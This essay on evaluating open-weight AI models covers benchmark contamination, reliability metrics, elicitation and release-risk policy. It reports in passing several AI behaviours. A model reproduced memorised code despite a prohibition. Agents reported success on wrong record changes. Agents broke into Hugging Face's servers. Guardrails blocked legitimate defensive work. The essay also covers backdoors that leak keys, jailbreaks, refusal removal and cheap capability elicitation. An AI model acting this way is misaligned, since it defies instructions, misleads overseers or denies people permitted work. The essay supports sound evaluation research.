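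Tasks where Opus retrieved the fix accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but the restrictions lowered that score by only 14 points. Opus could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, though it may have remembered some of the fixes.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar repairs. The agent receives a copy of the project with a single entry in its history, and the scaffold blocks access to GitHub, where the original projects are stored. The Center warns that these repairs may not close every route.

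A model without internet access can still use what it learned in training, because that is stored in its weights. This matters for GLM-5.3's security results. In the October 2026 test where about 80% of the successful runs examined drew on memorised code, Irregular itself had inserted the vulnerabilities into open-source code, according to Help Net Security. A model that has memorised the original code can find an inserted flaw by comparing the two versions.

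Memory helps much less with an undiscovered flaw that was in the original code all along. The test may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 would find new flaws. It is hard to say by how much, because the 80% includes runs where the remembered code gave the model an early clue and runs where it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Irregular has seen closed models do the same.

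Telling the model not to use its memory doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from reproducing remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so.

OpenAI also found memorised solutions when it audited SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these tasks required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not mention. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the software's release notes.

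A model that has seen the original fix can thus pass a faulty test because it knows which unstated details the test requires, while an equally capable model that has not seen the fix fails. New or unpublished tasks are a better safeguard against this than running the test on a machine without internet access, as long as the tasks aren't built from public code.

### Once in five attempts, or every time?

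Most scores are averages over tasks, which don't show how consistent a model is across repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of completing each task in any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. In five attempts at a task, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.4⁵) and an 8% chance of succeeding every time (0.6⁵). Researchers call these two measures pass@5 and pass^5.

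Another model might always complete 60% of the tasks and never complete the rest. It has the same average, but its at-least-once and every-time scores are both 60%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates such cases by repeating each task and sorting the tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the difference on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes them. It passes only if it leaves the right records in the right state and changes nothing else. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

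| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi trails Claude by nine points on average score but by 30 points on completing a task every time. Qwen completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but could do few of them reliably.

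The every-time score cannot be calculated from the average. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula (*c*/*n*)^*k* for the chance that *k* attempts all succeed, where *c* is the number of successes in *n* trials. This is a reasonable estimate for a single task. Applying it to Kimi's average of 57.4% gives about 0.0015% for 20 attempts, but the observed score was 17.6%, because Kimi completes some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

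When there are few runs, the usual formula for the at-least-once score gives too low a figure on average. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, putting 30% into the formula gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) instead calculates the share of possible groups of five runs that contain a success. Of the 252 possible groups, 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 92%.

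A user who wants to hand over work without checking each result needs the every-time score. An agent that issues refunds may pay the wrong customer before anyone notices, and a second attempt doesn't undo that. Averaged over the models that Li, Ko and colleagues tested, about 10% of failures were changes that went through but left the records wrong, and sometimes the agent reported success.

The at-least-once score suits someone who needs only one success, such as a mathematician looking for a proof that software can check, or an attacker practising on a private copy of a program.

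The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once in three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, and compares this with GPT-6 Astra's nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. A fair comparison would also need the number of attempts each model had at each scenario.

Published scores from a single run also don't show how consistently a model solves the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran one of Anthropic's Sonnet models five times on 87 tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so which of the other 12 counted as solved depended on the run. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond fixing reported bugs, scores were two to three times lower when models had to succeed in all three attempts rather than at least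 one.

### Defenders and deadlines

Cyber ranges without defenders, such as The Last Ones, overstate what an agent could do against a defended network. Suppose defenders had a 3% chance of noticing each of that range's 32 steps and stopped the attack as soon as they noticed one. An agent would get through all 32 steps unnoticed about 38% of the time, so a model that finishes 60% of its runs on the undefended range would finish about 23%. The 3% is invented and real defences vary widely, but the example shows how even weak monitoring could matter over a long attack.

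Business tests can be too easy in the same way. In Li, Ko and colleagues' tests, the simulated customers always cooperate and never change their minds about what they want.

Short time budgets, by contrast, understate a model's ability, because an agent that is still making progress when time runs out gets the same failing mark as one that is stuck. GLM-5.3 solved 25 more ExploitGym tasks with a six-hour budget than with a two-hour one. The two-hour score counted those tasks as failures, although the model could solve them. A low score under a tight limit is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and evaluators can often raise it with more effort.

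A cyber range can inflate an agent's score by omitting defenders and lower it by stopping the agent too early. These errors do not reliably cancel out. The same score may overstate what the agent could do against a well-defended company and understate what it could do against an unprotected one.

### What should a score report state?

A reader can correct for many of these problems if the evaluator publishes a few details with the score:

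- The scaffold, with its version, settings and tools. Z.ai gives these for GLM-5.3's security scores, which it measured in Anthropic's Claude Code, version 2.1.207, at maximum reasoning effort, with a temperature of 1.0 and no web tools, according to noze.
- The number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average, a best result or the share of tasks solved every time.
- The limits on tokens, turns and time, and how many runs ended because they reached a limit.
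- The cost per attempt and per solved task, including the cost of checking the results.
- The exposure checks: whether the tasks or their solutions were public before training, what the agent could look up during a run, and whether anyone searched the records of successful runs for remembered answers.

Keeping such records is practical even for a large benchmark. The security company NSFOCUS logged every task's messages, tool calls, timings, tokens and cost when it ran GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on CyberGym. NSFOCUS also reports that the agent could not see the repaired version of the program and carried no memory from one task to the next. These measures stop an agent from looking up answers or passing them between tasks, but only a search of the logs could show whether the model remembered answers from training.

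## How do evaluators find out what a model can do at its best?

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score a skilled, well-funded user could reach with the same model. Nobody knows the higher score, so evaluators can't measure the gap directly. They can only try harder to get a better score and see how far it rises.

How hard evaluators should try to bring out a model's abilities depends on whose use of the model they want to predict. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious users differ in technical ability, knowledge of the field and access to computing. A lone amateur and a criminal group with its own programmers would get different results from the same downloaded model.

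### From a better prompt to further training

The table lists the main ways to raise a score, roughly from cheap to costly.

| Means | What the evaluator does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Asks for a plan, or uses the answer format that the developer recommends | Staff time |
| Reminders to continue | Has the scaffold send a message when the model stops early | A few more tokens |
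| Tools | Provides a command line, a programming language or web access | Setting up the tools safely |
| Larger token budgets | Lets each attempt run longer | Rereading a longer record |
| More attempts | Repeats the task and keeps a success | Computing for each attempt, plus a verifier |
| Automated scaffold improvement | Has a model rewrite the prompts or the order of steps, and keeps what works | Many trial runs on practice tasks |
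| Further training | Changes the weights using examples or rewards from similar tasks | Data, expertise and processors |

Anyone who holds a model's weights can use all of these methods, while users of a closed model can train it only as far as its developer permits.

Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on a test of 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. The best prompt would score about 66% by luck alone. In its protocol, AISI therefore asks researchers to tune on different tasks from the ones they report, and to record the techniques that failed as well as those that worked.

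### The settings behind two government tests

AISI thinks its security results probably understate the open-weight models slightly, because it did no specific elicitation. It did not measure the gap, so "slightly" is a judgement. AISI repeated the comparison with a larger token budget, but that test was about how the models compare with each other and doesn't show how much higher any of them could score with more effort. AISI did retry a few tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had refused, and got past the refusals after a small number of repeats.

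CAISI made several choices that could affect GLM-5.2's scores. On the mathematics benchmarks, it used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. CAISI doesn't explain why, though a fixed place for the final answer may make grading more reliable. With the same weights, a loss of five points would have taken GLM-5.2 from 98.6% to 93.6% on the OTIS mathematics test, below all four comparison models.

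For ExploitBench, CAISI turned on AutoNudge, which, judging by its name, automatically reminds the model to continue. Without reminders, a model that pauses to report its progress can lose the rest of its budget, because the scaffold may treat the message as the end of the run.

CAISI also ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2. The compression method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly halves the memory a model needs but makes the weights less precise. CAISI chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version. To check that compression had done little harm to the model's performance, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test.

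Both of those tests use single questions, so they would barely show a small loss per step. If compression raised the error rate from 1% to 1.2% per step, the half-success length would fall from 69 steps to 57, but a score on single questions would drop by only 0.2 points. There is no sign that this happened to GLM-5.2, but the check could not have ruled it out.

Token budgets need the same care. CAISI weights tokens by type. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts 23%, and every token it reads, whether new or reread, adds another 2%. The budget was one million weighted tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. In the earlier example, the record starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 every turn. If the model writes half of each addition, one million weighted tokens would last about 280 turns. If every token counted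 in full, including each time it was reread, the same budget would last about 43 turns.

CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to differences in prompt, scaffold and token budget. It also tested the models only with their trained-in refusals intact. This probably mattered little for exploit development, because GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks.

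### Gains expressed as training compute

Gains from different techniques are hard to compare when they are measured on different benchmarks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise a model's score as much without the technique. For example, if tool use improves a score as much as training with five times the compute would, its gain is 5.

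The estimates of these gains come from published results rather than new experiments. When a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it, the ratio of the two models' training compute gave a lower bound on the gain. The other estimates assume that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. In one mathematics study, about 200 times the compute added 20 points and a better way of training the verifier added 8, so the better training method was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 200^(8/20), or 8.

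| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Training a model to use a calculator, search and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained verifier | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
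| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. As they acknowledge, the individual figures are not very reliable. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does best. The ratio also becomes very large where extra training hardly helps, and one estimate came to 1.2 million. For most agent tasks the ratio is meaningless, because a bare model cannot do them however long it is trained. The gains from different techniques can't simply be multiplied together, because two techniques may fix the same errors.

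Later works mostly repeat or extend these findings. AISI's protocol compares the effect of elicitation to that of increasing training compute 5 to 20 times, a comparison probably based on the same paper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a "purported" threefold gain every year from techniques applied after training. It also cites an estimate that using such techniques to cut training compute by a factor of ten requires somewhat more than ten times as much compute to run the model.

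*TasteVal* (October 2026) directly measured a much smaller gain, though in a different quantity. It tested how efficiently AI systems use computing for research experiments. A scaffold that gave Claude Opus 5 more thinking made it 1.38 times as efficient and raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may have had no effect. Opus 5 was already running at its maximum reasoning effort, whereas Davidson and colleagues' baselines were mostly plain models that didn't reason step by step unless asked. As developers build such techniques into their models, adding them from outside should help less.

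### What $36 of computing bought

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much a very small budget can improve an open-weight model's performance. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct eight hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, at an estimated cost of under $36. The tasks were security puzzles from a competition for high school students, 54 for practice and 36 for the final test.

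The team tried five kinds of improvement: more attempts, more turns per attempt, prompts that the model revised after a failure, training on the model's own successful runs, and an automated search for a better workflow. They did not allow help from a stronger model or hints from humans. None of the seven earlier evaluations they list, including some by OpenAI and Anthropic, had varied anything beyond the number of attempts and turns.

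Before any improvements, the agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt. The best result within the budget was above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%. Revising the prompt after each failure gave the largest gain, more than simply repeating the attempt. Training the model on only 33 successful runs also improved its results on unseen puzzles. But further training on the same runs made the model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

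Much of this gain comes from allowing several attempts. The baseline allowed one attempt, while the improved score counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. If all the puzzles had been equally hard for the model, a second attempt alone would have raised the score from 58% to 82%. The gain therefore applies to someone who can start over as often as they like, for example on a private copy of a program. On a live system, a failed attempt may lock an account or set off an alarm. Wei and colleagues used the success rate of a single attempt for that situation, and they advise evaluators to assess the two situations separately.

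The model was small and the puzzles were easy, so the 40% figure can't be used to estimate how much elicitation would improve GLM-5.3's performance on a long attack. But the methods were simple and the budget was tiny, so a more determined user could do better.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the results (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an adversary with strong expertise in training models and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

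The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it for biology on expert material, with access to a web browser, and for security on 264 puzzles, with access to a command line and a browser. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy defines "High" as the level at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm.

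The training clearly improved the model's results in biology, mostly by removing refusals and improving its use of the browser. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the experts' baseline. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained version beat o3 only once, by one point, and was generally the most capable of the open-weight models.

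The training hardly helped in security. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No version completed any of five cyber ranges unaided. Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, added at most four points. The team estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the puzzles.

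Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to release the model.

Only gpt-oss received the extra training, so the study's comparison with other open-weight models probably understates what those models could do and overstates gpt-oss's lead.

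The estimate of the model's own ceiling in security is weaker. Most of the failures the team saw were general, such as misjudging a tool's time limit, getting the format of a tool call wrong or dropping a promising approach too soon. A better scaffold can fix some such failures, and the team lists its use of basic scaffolds among the study's limitations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise calls the security scores probable lower bounds. The paper implies that the models had some success on the cyber ranges when they received hints, but the model card reports none.

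METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered five of the six urgent ones implemented and one only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for classing a model as "High", and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but without those thresholds they can't tell how far either model was from OpenAI's threshold for "High".

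METR conducted the review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text, although METR says its conclusions did not change. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

AISI's and CAISI's 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 did not go as far as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, even though GLM-5.2 is a stronger model. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI measured 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b and CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2, though they used different scaffolds. The finding that extra security training adds little may also apply only to gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already trained extensively as an agent.

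### Why the question stays open after release

Scaffolds keep improving after a model's release, and developers can retest their models with new ones. If the result is worrying, the developer of a closed model can restrict access, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies. Davidson and colleagues expected that 2023 models such as GPT-4 or Meta's open-weight Llama 2 might later become significantly more capable in some areas with only minor changes. They advise evaluators to treat any measurement of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound.

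Evaluators of a closed model may have a version without refusals, or permission to train it, which outsiders lack. This advantage gives some reason to believe that outsiders won't find abilities the evaluators missed. Evaluators lose it once the weights are public. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that attackers are then "on essentially the same footing".

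People without bad intentions can also make a model more capable after its release. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own work and publishes the new weights. OpenAI's threat model did not cover that case, and METR excluded it from its review.

Two things limit how much this matters. First, a scaffold cannot supply every skill a model lacks, and the security companies' tests showed no large gain in building exploits. Second, the ceiling of any one model may never be certain, but it loses practical importance as stronger open-weight models appear. By late 2026, an attacker has little reason to spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss-120b when they can download GLM-5.3.

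### When can an evaluator stop?

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder than showing that it has one, which takes only one clear success. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't give this bound. To get it, the evaluator chooses the measure, builds a similar test task, tries to get the model's best performance on it and extrapolates from the result.

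Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and publishing the evidence that it has. This is a sensible minimum, but a score can level off with one method and still rise with another. In OpenAI's biology tests, taking a majority vote over more answers didn't improve the score, but further training did. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents whose job was to train other models. On a hard mathematics benchmark, using about 14 million more tokens led to only one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agents had spent the tokens refining their initial strategy. A plateau like this shows that more tokens won't help, but a person might still raise the score by suggesting a different strategy.

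Hints can show whether a better scaffold is likely to help. OpenAI prepared each of its cyber ranges in three versions: one with only the goal, one with a rough plan and one with part of the solution. If a model fails even with the plan, a scaffold that only improves planning is unlikely to help. If the model succeeds with the plan, the evaluator should keep working on the scaffold.

How close a model's score is to the level of concern also matters. Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by acting at a lower score than the one considered dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 rules, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts and treated a threshold as reached once the model passed half of the tasks.

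Evaluators can use odds to estimate roughly how large such a buffer should be. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the rise from 58% to 81% roughly tripled the odds of solving a puzzle. If the level of concern is a score of 50% and elicitation could at most triple the odds, an evaluator could reasonably stop with a model that scores 5%, which could reach about 14%, but not with one that scores 35%, which could reach about 62%. That tripling cost only $36 in computing, so an evaluator worried about an adversary with a million dollars would need a wider margin.

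## What does this mean for judging the risk of releasing weights?

A developer cannot recall published weights, so the risk of releasing them depends on the most capable system anyone builds with them while copies circulate. That system may use a scaffold that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

Withdrawing an open-weight model from its official source achieves little. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. It eventually disappeared from its official source, but copies still circulate widely.

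The same weights can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA write that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk", which also depends on how people use the model and what safeguards surround it. Both companies publicly support open weights, and their guidance is for firms that want to use such models safely, but someone who intends harm will leave the safeguards out. Research has also found that people can misuse combinations of models that evaluators had judged safe individually.

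### A 5% success rate

Suppose a developer will withhold any model that completes a certain attack in at least half of its attempts. A new model succeeds in 5% of attempts, so the developer publishes the weights. If a user can recognise success and start again after a failure, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and fourteen give 51%. AISI estimates that a long run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, and at that price fourteen attempts would cost about $640. If a better scaffold tripled the odds of success, the rate per attempt would rise to about 14%, and five attempts would give a 52% chance.

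The developer's rule would be safer if it covered a series of attempts. To keep the chance of success in ten attempts below 50%, the rate per attempt has to be below 6.7%. To also allow for a scaffold that triples the odds of success on each attempt, the measured rate has to be below about 2.3%.

Measuring such low rates takes many runs. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 2.3% takes about 130 runs without a success, or around $6,000 at $46 each. A developer can afford that, but government evaluators made only ten runs per model on The Last Ones.

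Extra attempts help less if the 5% is an average over different targets. The model might always succeed against one target in twenty and never against the others. Someone who wants to attack a particular organisation would then probably fail however often they tried, but a criminal who would accept any victim could try all twenty.

### Compared with what people can already do

Defenders of open release reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. If an attacker could do the same damage without the new model, withholding it would not prevent that damage. A fair assessment therefore compares the model with closed models, older open-weight models, and the tools and expertise people already use.

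The comparison with closed models has to include their safeguards, which can fail. When the nonprofit Far.ai tested Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, it discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions on many subjects. But a closed model's developer can block a jailbreak once it learns of it and ban the people who use it, so a misuser can't rely on access to a closed model as they can on a downloaded copy. An assessment that treats a closed model as freely available will therefore understate the risk a release adds.

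Older open-weight models are a firmer baseline, because their holders can keep them indefinitely. OpenAI used both baselines in its worst-case study of gpt-oss.

Estimating marginal risk still requires assessing whole systems. Suppose an older open-weight model completes an attack 10% of the time in a simple scaffold and 25% in a good one, while a new model completes it 20% and 45% of the time. The new model seems to add 10 percentage points with simple scaffolds, but it adds 20 with good ones. An evaluator who compared the new model in a good scaffold with the old one in a simple scaffold would get 35 points, wrongly attributing the effect of the better scaffold to the release. Evaluators therefore need to put the same effort into scaffolding both models.

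The marginal risk of a release depends partly on how soon another developer would have published an equally capable model. Because the frontier moves every few months, many releases add only a few months of exposure, but even that reduces the time defenders have to prepare. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a period when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities spread without safeguards. It estimates that lag at four to seven months in security, so a release that came three months earlier would take away much of defenders' preparation time.

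Small increases in risk also add up. If each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by four percentage points over the previous one, the chance would go from 5% to 45%. An evaluator can detect this total increase by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the open-weight models that were public on a certain date.

The marginal risk of a release also depends on what other developers do. Transformer raises the concern that careless releases strengthen the case for further careless ones, since a developer can argue that there is little point in holding back when dangerous models will exist anyway. By the same reasoning, if the leading developers all held back, the next release would add more risk, because no equivalent model would be available to download.

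### DeepSeek's relative thresholds

DeepSeek adopted a version of the marginal-risk argument as company policy in December 2026. The company assigns a model to one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models. The table is based on IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

| Tier | Capability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
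| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict mitigation, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek can show a sufficient safety margin below its red lines and records this internally |

DeepSeek assigns a model separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could therefore be in L1 for chemical and biological risks and L2 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek also evaluates downloadable weights separately from the service on its website and API.

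Because the tiers are relative, a competitor's release can move a model into a lower tier. If the policy had applied in the summer of 2026, a model equal to GLM-5.2 in security would have been in L2 while GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model. Once the stronger Kimi K3 was available for download, the same model would have been in L1, where DeepSeek requires no red-line analysis. Relative tiers make sense if the only concern is what a release adds to existing capabilities, but they don't limit the total risk from a series of releases.

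A weaker model can also add risk by being easier to run. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. A model that runs on a laptop and is slightly less capable than the best open-weight model could give many more people access to nearly the same abilities, but it would still count as L1.

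The red lines in L2 and L3 are a better safeguard against gradual accumulation, provided that they don't move with the frontier. But DeepSeek could follow this policy, test a model without guardrails, and still underestimate what the model can do if it used a simple scaffold or a small budget. Outsiders may have no way to tell, because the company judges the safety margin for L3 itself and records it internally.

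### What refusals prevent

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the few safeguards a developer can build into the weights. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals with 30 single requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

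In contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten agentic tasks from ExploitBench, in which it had up to 300 turns to develop an attack. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive work when the request isn't openly malicious. Much of this work looks the same whether an attacker or a security tester asks for it, so an attacker can easily avoid a refusal that depends on stated intent. In a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations.

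The safety nonprofit SaferAI found even fewer refusals in GLM-5.2. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive security or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the security benchmark with it. These results don't necessarily contradict CAISI's, because the two groups used different tasks and CAISI's single requests had openly harmful purposes.

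Refusal training has improved in at least some Chinese open-weight models. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek models gave detailed harmful answers to 95–100% of requests that used public jailbreaks, compared with 5–12% for US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. The US group included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so open-weight models don't necessarily have weak refusals.

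CAISI did not test abliteration, which removes refusals by altering the weights, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards of open-weight models "effectively meaningless". Refusals may still deter casual users who don't know how to remove them. But one person who does know how can share an altered copy, so a release assessment should assume that people who want to misuse the model will have a version that doesn't refuse.

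Filters outside the model have the same weakness. Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against written rules. A company can use such a filter to keep its customers from misusing a model, but someone running the model privately can leave it out.

### What still limits misuse

Even if models don't refuse, someone planning an attack still needs skill, hardware and a model that can do the hard steps. Some of these limits may weaken quickly.

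Building a good scaffold is difficult, and security companies found that even strong models worked best with experienced researchers. Using a published scaffold takes much less skill, and experts can put some of their knowledge into prompts and checks for others to use. The number of people who can build a system may therefore be a poor guide to how many can use one.

**Hardware.** Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a server with about eight specialised processors. Processors in the small-budget elicitation experiment rented for about $4.50 an hour each. At that price, eight would cost about $36 an hour, although newer and larger processors probably cost more. The cost would deter some amateurs but few criminal groups. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.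 Hardware for the largest models could be one, but controlling it would have no effect on models that run on a personal device.

Kimi K3 produced no full exploit on ExploitBench, so in July 2026 an assessor could reasonably have considered exploit development an important limit on what open-weight models add. GLM-5.3, launched in August, did produce complete attacks on that benchmark, so an assessment that relied on this limit would have been out of date within about a month.

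**Defended targets.** Monitoring reduces the value of extra attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, a 20% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, and a 75% chance of failing unnoticed. An attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed without the alarm, but with it the chance of success is 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. Defences are less effective at reducing total harm when an attacker can move on to other targets. Against 1,000 companies with these defences, the same attacker could expect about 200 successes.

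These calculations don't carry over to biology. Someone with a harmful biological design still has to get materials and do laboratory work, and testing the result is slower and more expensive than running a program. Ten attempts could take months and might attract attention. But a single success could do far more damage, so even a low probability of success may be unacceptable.

The evidence on biological risk is also separate, because AISI's study covered only security. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US models. The test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

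### Reports of actual misuse

There is little public evidence of serious harm from open-weight language models. In December 2025, Transformer found few concrete examples of people using DeepSeek models to cause serious harm, though it mentioned reports of some cyberattacks. Such reports help in judging marginal risk only if they describe what the model did. A model that polished a fraudulent email probably added little, but one that found a way into a network may have given the attacker a skill they lacked.

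Some of the better-documented cases of misuse involve closed models, partly because their developers can see how the models are used. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would have had no comparable record.

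Counts of known incidents are therefore a poor basis for comparing closed and open-weight models. Suppose investigators learn of half of all misuse cases involving closed models but only one in twenty involving open-weight models. Ten known cases with closed models and one with open-weight models would then each mean about 20 actual cases. The real detection rates are unknown, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that open-weight models are safe, and it isn't evidence of hidden harm.

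Open weights also expose their users to tampered models. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. When the model ran as a coding agent in Codex, a particular trigger made it leak a project's passwords and keys. In a separate study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

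These were research demonstrations, not known attacks on users. They matter for release decisions because the original developer can't stop others from distributing altered copies. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a digital signature to confirm that a download matches the published file, since tests of a model's behaviour can't establish where it came from. A signature helps users avoid tampered copies, but it doesn't stop someone from deliberately using an altered model.

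### Hugging Face's defence

Open-weight models can help defenders when closed models refuse to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. When the company investigated, the guardrails on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News. Hugging Face then used open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, to help investigate the breach and defend itself.

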